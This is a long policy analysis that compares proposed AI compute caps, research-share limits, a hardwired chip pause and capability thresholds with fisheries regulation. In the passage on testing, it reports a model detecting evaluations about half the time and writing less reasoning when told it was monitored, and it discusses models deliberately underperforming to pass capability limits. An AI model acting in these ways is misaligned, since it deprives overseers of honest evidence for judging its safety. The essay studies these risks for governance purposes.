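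A cap on training runs that doesn't limit the total number of chips becomes more fragile as that number grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause in which countries go on building data centres for permitted uses. Suppose a country would need 12 months to make a dangerous advance in secret with all its chips. If its stock of chips doubles every year, the time needed would fall to six months after one year and three months after two, even if everyone had obeyed the rules until then. The paper argues that a voluntary agreement lasts only while each country has time to respond to the other's secret advance.

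### A cap on the share used for research

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a milder rule. Companies could keep all their chips but use only 15 per cent of their compute to improve AI capabilities (Larsen and Dean, 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). They would have to use the rest for other purposes, such as serving customers or safety research.

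Nobody could enforce this without knowing how companies use their chips, so the proposal begins with regular disclosures that an outside auditor checks. A company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, and information about the user, the model or the data. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Capabilities work includes:

- experiments to improve algorithms or data
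- generating or filtering training data
- training more capable models
- running models inside the company to help with any of this

A job that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. So does the part of customer service whose output the company later uses for training. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with this example, in which the paced company is slightly above the 15 per cent they recommend:

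| Use of compute | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Companies own many types of chip, so the auditor also needs a common unit. The simplest version, using MIRI's definition of an H100, is:

H100-equivalent hours = hours used × chip's speed ÷ H100's speed

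A chip twice as fast as an H100 that runs for 100 hours counts as 200 H100-hours. The unit has the same form as the kilowatt-days that the EU once used to limit cod fishing, since both multiply a machine's rating by time. It also has the same weakness, because the same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on the software and the network connecting them, as *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out. A company could increase its useful research compute by improving either, without increasing the H100-hours counted.

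A fixed conversion rate can also distort the share. If one type of chip is much better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests, a company could serve customers on those chips and save its others for research. The website version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, so that outsiders could at least challenge the ratios. Companies would also describe a random sample of the projects they had classified as something other than capabilities research.

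A compute cap must also specify whose compute counts. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, while much of Google's is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. For a parent company with 100 units of compute and a laboratory that uses 30 of them, a limit of 15 per cent would allow the laboratory 15 units if calculated from the company's total, but only 4.5 if calculated from the laboratory's use.

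### How much delay 15 per cent would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing pace. A crude check gives a similar figure. In their example, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of an unrestricted company's compute, including the customer data used for training. Reducing that to the recommended 15 per cent would be a 4.4-fold cut. Pistillo and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, so the cut would undo about one year of growth. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues more generally that each step in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up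 a large share loses less ground than one might expect.

The check leaves out the effect on research, which is the proposal's main answer to substitution. Experiments and in-house AI systems doing research both count towards the 15 per cent, so a company could not simply shift its compute from training runs to finding better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a rule which only delays training runs would let unused software improvements pile up. Capabilities could then jump when training resumed, or a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime.

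The cap would not restrict human researchers or what they can learn from small experiments. It would still slow research considerably if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right and researchers can't make up for missing experiments. If their first is right, companies could offset much of the cap's effect by hiring more researchers.

The total amount of compute can also grow. A company that doubled its chips every year would be doing as much capabilities research as before in a little over two years, while still using only 15 per cent of its compute for it. It would also have a new reason to expand, since every extra unit of research requires nearly six units of other work. This seems to resemble a rule that lets a fleet fish for cod on 15 per cent of its days without limiting the number of days. Larsen and Dean say the delay would most likely be insufficient, and they want governments to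 use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

Classification could fail sooner. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define capabilities work precisely and that many cases are borderline. The website version estimates that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when companies try to mislead the auditor. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

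Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem in an earlier plan from the same group, *How to pace the US frontier*. They suggested that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety work, and to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work. An auditor would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company would gain little from secretly working on capabilities if its rivals could read the results. The percentages would also change as tests showed how fast models were improving, so regulators could respond to substitution they had not foreseen.

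Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues favour shifting resources away from the riskiest research only after automated research crosses a defined risk threshold. They are not sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. Waiting avoids an unnecessary limit, but a company might already have the better algorithms by the time the limit applied.

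### Chips that can't train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would make only inference chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would monitor existing training chips and retire them as replacements arrived. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years if both the United States and China took part.

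The plan depends on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. Three of its authors explain in Mint that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips and relies on a single German company for their mirrors. The plan also depends on the scale of cheating required, since anyone who wanted to cheat by going significantly beyond Astra would need to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else.

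This seems closer to a rule on fishing gear than to a limit on the number of boats. Companies could buy as many inference chips as they wanted and run approved models for as long as they liked. The authors see this as an advantage because people would keep the economic benefits of AI. Holliday argues that the restriction would also stop AI systems from training their successors, since they would use the same chips.

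But much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers for a model to learn from, which is inference. If the new chips could run any model, a developer could generate the answers on them and keep a small stock of old chips for the training itself. The proposal partly addresses this by suggesting that the new chips could be restricted to approved models, and that some could have one model's parameters built permanently into their circuits. A developer could still use an approved model to write training data or look for better algorithms.

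Those algorithms would determine how long the pause could last, as the authors acknowledge. Suppose that today's frontier takes 100,000 chips, and that a cheat has the same number of months and chips of the same speed:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 412 | 2 |
| 2.2-fold | 1,940 | 38 |
| 1.3-fold | 26,900 | 7,250 |

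At either of the two faster rates, taken from the estimates of past progress described earlier, a frontier training run would be easy to hide well before the ten years were over. A pause would probably slow the improvement, especially if most of the gains appear only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. The plan therefore depends on that finding being right, or on adding a research limit like MIRI's. The plan could let scientists keep using training chips in internationally governed preserves, for declared and transparent work, but that work could itself produce better algorithms.

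The authors also warn that the existing developers could become protected monopolists, because nobody else could train a competing model. Holders of fishing licences benefited similarly when governments stopped issuing new ones. The developers might then support the pause, or at least resist it less.

### Tradable compute allowances

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade scheme to reduce the computation used to run AI models. A regulator would issue a limited number of allowances, and companies could sell those they didn't need. The scheme is meant to cut emissions and help universities and small companies compete, not to slow the growth of capabilities. It therefore encourages substitution by design, since a company that found a way to give the same answers with less compute could sell its spare allowances.

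They offer DeepSeek as evidence that scarce compute encourages efficiency. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because DeepSeek's largest saving came from a type of design that predates the export controls. But if they are right, allowances would fail to limit capability, because developers would respond with the same efficiency gains that make allowances attractive for reducing emissions.

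Existing pollution schemes distribute free allowances in two main ways. A regulator can base them on past use:

allowances = past use × reduction factor

With a reduction factor of 0.9, a company that used 10²⁷ FLOP in the base year would be allowed 9 × 10²⁶. This limits the total, but it gives the largest allowances to the companies that used the most. Companies that expected such a rule would have a reason to use more compute beforehand, much as canneries on the Fraser River expanded in the 1890s to get more licences.

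The regulator can instead base allowances on what a company produces:

allowances = output × benchmark × adjustment for the company

The benchmark is the compute allowed per unit of output, such as a million tokens. A regulator might set it at 90 per cent of the industry average. A company that doubled its output would receive twice as many allowances, so this version limits waste but not total compute. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google has cut emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, while AI's total emissions have kept rising because people use it more.

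Tradable compute allowances are more like the hull and engine units of Australia's prawn fishery, which owners could also trade, than like individual fishing quotas. A buyer can still get more out of each unit. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to shrink the allowances as fast as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that would mean a cut of about two-thirds a year, whereas pollution schemes usually cut their allowances by a few per cent.

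## Limits on what AI systems can do, compared with catch quotas

A regulator who limited what AI models can do, rather than the compute used to build and run them, would not have to tighten the limit whenever algorithms improved. A quota of 1,000 tonnes of halibut allows 1,000 tonnes whether or not the boats have sonar, and a limit on capability would apply however a developer had reached it. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals along these lines. But a catch quota works only if somebody can weigh the fish, and there is no agreed way to measure what a model can do.

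### What to measure

A rule based only on harm would let courts assess what has already happened, but it would be like fining fishers after the cod had gone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to answer for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability alone can keep the public safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No court could undo that damage, and few companies could pay for it.

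Limits could instead apply to estimated risk, which depends on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Lifland and colleagues think this would be ideal if a government did it well, because companies would have a reason to choose safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. But estimating risk takes a lot of judgement, so the approach is vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

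Capability is somewhat like the weight of a catch, since testers can try to measure it before anyone comes to harm. But capability alone doesn't determine how dangerous a model is, so proposals often combine it with a requirement for safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get such help from it, and delay the model if the safeguards weren't ready.

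### Thresholds set by law or by agreement

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. To pace the frontier, he prefers "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" to capping compute. The block would apply only if safety had not improved to match. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the essay suggests no values for them. Amodei had already conceded in his September essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out.

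Unlike a fisher with a fixed quota, an AI company could pass one of Amodei's thresholds by showing that its safeguards had improved. The closest fishing rule seems to be the EU's offer of extra fishing effort in return for avoiding cod, but usually nobody could show the required reduction in cod deaths. A company's claim that its safeguards match its model's abilities may be just as hard to check.

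Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, arguing that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

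Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that he and Brockman don't say where the first limit would lie, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. They rely on shared standards among developers, while Amodei wants a law. They also complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, which suggests why a voluntary limit would be hard to sustain.

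### A closed season for new models

Amodei's speed limit restricts an input. For an initial 60 to 90 days, perhaps, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, but could use it for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. ChinaTalk similarly groups limits on AI-automated research with limits on compute. The wait seems most like a closed season, which keeps boats in port for part of the year but doesn't limit what they catch afterwards.

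Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days. With no required wait, its researchers always have a model less than 60 days old. If they must wait 90 days before using each new model, the newest one they can use is between 90 and 150 days old. They keep working with that model, so how much the rule slows them depends on how much better the newer ones are.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which the company has adopted as an experiment, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if it continued throughout. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.

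The longer wait's projected effect also depends on the rule covering every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer could therefore make ten small upgrades, none of them significant on its own, and put each to work immediately. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each upgrade with the last model that completed its wait, which again requires a measure of capability.

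Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The company's other research continues in the meantime, and any better methods it finds can go into the postponed run. Similarly, a fishing fleet can fit new sonar during a closed season and catch more fish when the season reopens.

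### Perplexity as the unit

OpenAI's candidate for a common measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman call it their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

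log-perplexity = −average of log(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Its log-perplexity would be 0.69. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published some of the company's scores. The second column below converts them to perplexity, assuming the usual natural logarithms:

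| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97–2.01 | Further transformative abilities, so far unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He set no value for the limit.

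Perplexity has an advantage over compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer pretrain a stronger model with the same chips, perplexity falls but compute stays the same. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces a comment in which a METR employee, speaking personally, gave this reason for preferring perplexity to compute alone.

But perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, released between them, scored better because it was larger. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2. This suggests that perplexity is more like the length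 of a prawn net's headrope than the weight of the catch. It is a better unit than the one it would replace, but developers can still raise capability in ways it doesn't measure.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because they train on different data and test on different text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders generally can't see, but Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same dataset. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief still warned that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

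A legal limit would give developers a reason to score badly. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 look weaker than they were when judged by how well they predict code, because of their training data. A developer could exploit this by leaving text that resembles the test out of the training data. An inspector would probably need several secret test sets on different subjects, and would have to run the models on them rather than rely on the companies' figures.

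The lowest possible log-perplexity is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some text is inherently unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would cover 44 per cent of the remaining distance if the minimum is 0.60, but only 15 per cent if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a regulator couldn't assume that equal improvements in the score carried equal risk.

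### Can testers count what a model can do?

Tests of what models can do avoid some of these problems, but their results depend heavily on how the tester runs them. Pachocki describes a pretrained model as having latent abilities, which developers draw out with prompts or further training. Two testers using different prompts or software could therefore get different scores for the same model. If the limit lay between those scores, whether the model was legal would depend on which score was used.

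The higher score is usually more relevant to a safety limit, because users can write better software for a model after its release, whereas a halibut doesn't get heavier after it is landed. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find one may only mean that the testers used the wrong software. Regulators would need to give testers the best available tools and enough time, and repeat the tests as the tools improved.

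Models can also detect when they are being tested. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so around half the time. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down a lot less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it.

Astra's ability to spot tests makes its good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that Astra hid anything. A high score is still informative, because a model can't fake the solution to a hard problem. But a model could fail on purpose, and under a capability limit a developer needs a low score to be allowed to continue.

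Misreported landings are a milder version of the problem of models concealing their abilities. New England's crews seem to have behaved differently when no observer was aboard, and one fleet owner recorded cod as haddock, but an inspector who could reach the fish could identify and weigh them again. If a model conceals an ability, an auditor who repeats the test may get the same wrong answer. Auditors would need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use or signs of the ability inside the network.

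### Knowing the catch only after training

Boats land fish gradually, so a manager can close the season as the total catch approaches the quota. PYMNTS notes that AI developers often learn what a new model can do only after building it. By then the company has the model that a limit on capabilities was meant to prevent. A government could forbid its release, but the company might still use it internally, and thieves might steal it. ChinaTalk adds that holding back releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by requiring risk assessments when training or internal use begins, and by letting the government block either.

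Cod quotas had a related weakness, since a crew could discover it was over quota after the fish were dead in the net. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits compute because a regulator can at least estimate it in advance.

Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so they could test these and stop if one came too close to a threshold. Perplexity suits this well because developers can measure it at any point in pretraining. Other abilities are harder to detect early because a half-trained model may not yet have learned to use tools or reason at length, and so could do poorly on a test that the finished model would pass easily. The limit would therefore need a safety margin, and nobody knows how large it should be.

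Small models could give a regulator an earlier warning that a planned run would cross a perplexity limit. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss, which is the same as log-perplexity, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI also found some abilities hard to predict, and Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Even an accurate forecast of the loss might therefore not show what the model would be able to do.

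Compute could serve as a first filter, roughly the role Pistillo and colleagues give to thresholds. A company planning a large training run would have to notify the regulator, forecast the model's perplexity and test the model during training, but whether the run could continue would depend on the test results. Errors in the compute threshold would then matter less than under a cap, provided the regulator lowered the threshold often enough to catch efficient models. When the EU ended its effort limits for cod, it similarly kept a ceiling on engine power alongside the quotas.

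### Critics who want more

Lifland supports mandatory assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and wants a longer waiting period. But he disagrees with Amodei about compute, and would rather cap the share that companies use for AI research. He argues that contested judgements about which models are too dangerous are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he would still rather have a government make them than the companies. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

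Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He also thinks that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The disagreement over a pause is partly about how long that research will take, which existing evidence can't settle.

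Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic's concession is too small. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous point. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait.

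Other critics worry more about enforcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date of Anthropic's postponed run nor any proof of the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, which makes the delay more credible but doesn't let anyone check the dates. The company also decides itself which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

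Amodei's answer is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. There they could check internal records that outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz thinks this was an excellent commitment but says companies have not given evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doesn't know how a law could specify risk reports that would be difficult for companies to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own use.

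Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than either company. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would remove the argument over which safeguards justify passing the next threshold, but somebody would still have to judge, before or during training, whether a model was going to be superintelligent.

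## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

No government has yet capped the compute that developers may use to train AI, so the main AI rules to set beside the fisheries are American export controls on chips:

| Case | What was limited | What stayed free | What people did | How fast | What regulators did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia salmon | Number of boats | Boat size, engines, gear | Built bigger boats, more of them seiners | Replacement boats had three times the tonnage in the first year | Limited tonnage, length and gear; bought back licences |
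| Southeast Alaska salmon | Boat length | Width and depth | Built wider, deeper boats | Average tonnage of new boats nearly trebled in about 50 years | Kept the limit |
| EU cod | Engine power × days | Choice of days and grounds | Fished more where cod were common | Visible in tracking data within four years | Ended the limit in 2017 |
| Australian prawns | Hull and engine units | Layout, electronics, true engine power | Designed boats and engines to measure less | Units out of date in about 15 years | Limited net length instead, and cut it |
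| British Columbia halibut | Total catch, then also licences | Crew, hours, unused licences | Raced for the fish | Season fell from 65 days to 6 in ten years | Introduced individual quotas |
| Chip exports to China | Chips above both a performance and a link-speed threshold | Number of chips, software | Bought chips with slower links and improved the software | Within a year | Changed the measurements |
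| Chip exports to China | Where chips could go | Renting chips abroad | Rented from data centres in South-East Asia | Within about three years | Required licences for large rentals |

The parallels are inferences. The table can't show how often input controls fail, because economists may be more likely to study fisheries where something went wrong.

### Patterns that recur

The comparison has the strongest evidence where companies design products around whatever a rule measures. Examples from fishing include Alaska's wide 58-foot seiners and Australia's under-rated engines, and examples from AI include Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips. The two chips match the thresholds so closely that there is little doubt Nvidia designed them to stay within the limits.

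Regulators in both fields also kept adding rules, although the evidence for this parallel is weaker. In British Columbia, they added restrictions to the original limit on boat numbers for about 13 years, and BIS revised or extended its chip rules several times between 2022 and 2026. But some of the American changes, such as the decision to license the H20 within months of restricting it, seem to reflect shifts in policy rather than responses to substitution by Chinese buyers.

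Units of measurement can become less reliable in both fields. Training compute became a less reliable guide to capability within about two years of the first legal threshold, when OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. Australia's hull and engine units for fishing boats took about 15 years to go out of date. But OpenAI wasn't evading a limit, because no threshold stops anyone from using more compute. The GPT-5 case is therefore evidence of technological creep, but only weak evidence of how developers would respond to a cap.

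### How long a fixed limit lasts

A fixed limit loses its effect as people learn to get more from each permitted unit. If efficiency grows by the same factor every year, then after t years each unit does factorᵗ times as much work. The limit's original effect is gone when that equals the size of the cut:

years = ln(size of the cut) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor)

A halving counts as a cut of 2. With catchability growing by 3.2 per cent a year, the fishing factor is 1.032, so technology offsets a halving of effort after 0.693 ÷ 0.0315, or about 22 years. For AI, Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The formula gives these results:

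| Yearly efficiency factor | Years to offset a halving | Years to offset a tenfold cut | Years to offset a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.032 (fishing) | 22 | 73 | 146 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

MIRI's draft treaty would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, one of today's best models. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by a factor of 3 each year, developers could match Astra under that ceiling after 5.7 years, or after 18 months if it fell by a factor of 60 each year. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research.

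AI improves much faster than fishing gear, but fast improvement is normal for software. Hoyle cites a study of 1,757 areas of technology covered by US patents, in which the slowest improved by about 2 per cent a year and the fastest nearly always depended on software. He also cites a study of 53 technologies whose long-run progress wandered randomly around a steady exponential trend. The steady trend supports using a constant factor in the formula, but the random variation means the true date could be well before or after the calculated one.

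A cap could make these figures too short by slowing the improvement itself. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. If that compute stays fixed, the model reduces to:

yearly improvement = constant × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose efficiency is growing threefold a year when a tenfold cut begins. If β is 0, growth continues at that rate and offsets the cut in 2.1 years. If β is 0.5, it takes 3.9 years, and if β is 1, it takes 8.2. These values of β are only illustrations. A cut in experimental compute would lengthen all three times. But the model leaves out any effect of additional researchers, human or AI.

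Gundlach and colleagues also give a reason to expect slower gains. If the benefits of better methods depend on scale, small developers' algorithms have improved at a pace much closer to that of hardware. Barnett reported in his earlier study that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If a cap slowed everyone's algorithmic progress to that pace, it would take 8.8 years to offset a tenfold cut in compute.

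The figures could instead be too long, because a cap would give researchers more reason to look for efficient methods. In the comments on *Cruxes for overhang*, a forum post about compute caps, one reader argued that researchers who expect twice as much compute for their next model look for different improvements from researchers who expect no more. The reader suspected that leading developers were neglecting large savings that could be tested with little compute, such as arithmetic with shorter numbers. DeepSeek later trained V3 this way, but the necessary feature was already in chips that Nvidia had designed for all its customers. The post's writer doubted that developers would leave such large savings unused.

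The evidence for a slowdown is somewhat better than the case for redirected effort, which rests mainly on argument, because it includes experiments, though only on small models. Neither accounts for AI systems doing the research themselves, which METR thinks explains most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace.

### No total catch behind the rule

When fishers in British Columbia worked around the limits on boats, other rules still protected the salmon and halibut. But no law sets a maximum capability for AI, so if developers found a way around a compute cap, capability would rise.

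Fisheries without a catch limit are therefore a closer match for AI, and their results are mixed. Fleets overfished both when Australia limited them by units of hull size and engine power and when the Faroe Islands limited fishing days. But Australia's prawn stocks were out of serious trouble by 2026, after managers had changed the unit and kept adjusting how much fishing they allowed.

Fish also become harder to catch as fleets take more of them. *Evolution of global marine fishing fleets and the response of fished resources* (Rousseau, Watson and colleagues, 2019) estimated that fishing effort had more than doubled since 1950 in all but the most industrialised regions. In most countries, the catch per unit of effort, adjusted for better technology, fell by more than 80 per cent between 1950 and 2015. Hoyle adds that the world's fleets caught fewer tonnes per unit of engine power and time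 in 2012 than in 1950, mainly because there were fewer fish. So scarcity cancelled out much of the gains from better boats and electronics. AI seems to have the opposite tendency, because today's models help developers build better ones.

### After a cap ends

Governments can buy and scrap boats, but they can't do the same with algorithms. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. When a compute cap ended, developers would still have every method they had found under it, and could apply those methods to all the chips accumulated in the meantime. AI researchers call this stored-up potential for rapid progress an overhang.

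Suppose a cap holds the largest training runs at their current size for two years while companies keep buying chips for other purposes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so without the cap it would have grown 25-fold. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, developers under the cap would still make progress equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Once the cap ended, they could make up most of the 25-fold increase in compute in the time it takes to train one model.

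*Cruxes for overhang* treats a full catch-up like this as one extreme and a permanent delay, with progress resuming at its old rate, as the other. The post places the truth between the two, partly because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A jump also requires the cap to end suddenly or developers to evade it, so a cap that rises gradually carries less risk.

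*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after a pause and found no clear examples. The land speed record came closest, but it caught up only partially and didn't stay there. The US Navy's growth between the world wars looked somewhat similar but seemed to have different causes. These cases are weak evidence about a compute cap, because a stalled technology usually gets little attention, whereas AI research and chip production could both continue under a cap.

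The size of the jump would depend on which chips the rule let companies keep. Larsen and Dean's 15 per cent limit lets companies keep all their chips, so in their example a company could more than quadruple its work on capabilities as soon as the limit ended. The hardwired pause would retire the old training chips, so developers would presumably have to wait for factories to produce new ones before training a much larger model.

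British Columbia's six-day halibut season shows how quickly idle capacity can come into use. But the regulator could close that season when the boats reached the total catch allowed, and nothing similar would stop AI developers from using idle compute after a cap ended.

### Few suppliers, but no recall

Regulators have a big advantage with chips that they lacked with boats, because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, while many shipyards could build a trawler. Barnett notes that the memory for these chips also comes from a handful of suppliers. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith considers this supply chain a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to slow AI. He works at Anthropic but was giving his own views.

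The advantage applies mostly to new chips, because chips already sold are, in Barnett's view, considerably harder to track. He also warns that developers are learning to train one model across many separate clusters, so a large run could use clusters that are each too small to monitor. A workaround can also spread quickly in a concentrated industry. Once Nvidia had designed the H800, any Chinese company could buy it, whereas every Alaskan owner who wanted a wider boat had to have one built or find one for sale.

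Mistakes are easier to correct in fishing than in AI. A manager who allows too much fishing can cut the limit when the stock falls, and the fish may recover, though New England's cod did not. If a compute cap was too loose and a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, lowering the cap afterwards would not remove the model. Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also creates many copies of a model on different machines, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all.

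Not every mistake would be so serious, since most models are not catastrophically dangerous. But a regulator may not learn that a cap is too loose until somebody has trained a dangerous model. MIRI's aims are a reason for caution about Barnett's policy advice, but they don't weaken his point about copying, which is true because models are software.

### Buying a year or two

Fisheries regulators wanted restraint to last as long as people kept fishing. Many AI proposals aim for a shorter period, such as the extra year or two Amodei would like for safety research or the year Larsen and Dean want for negotiations. Carlsmith also thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

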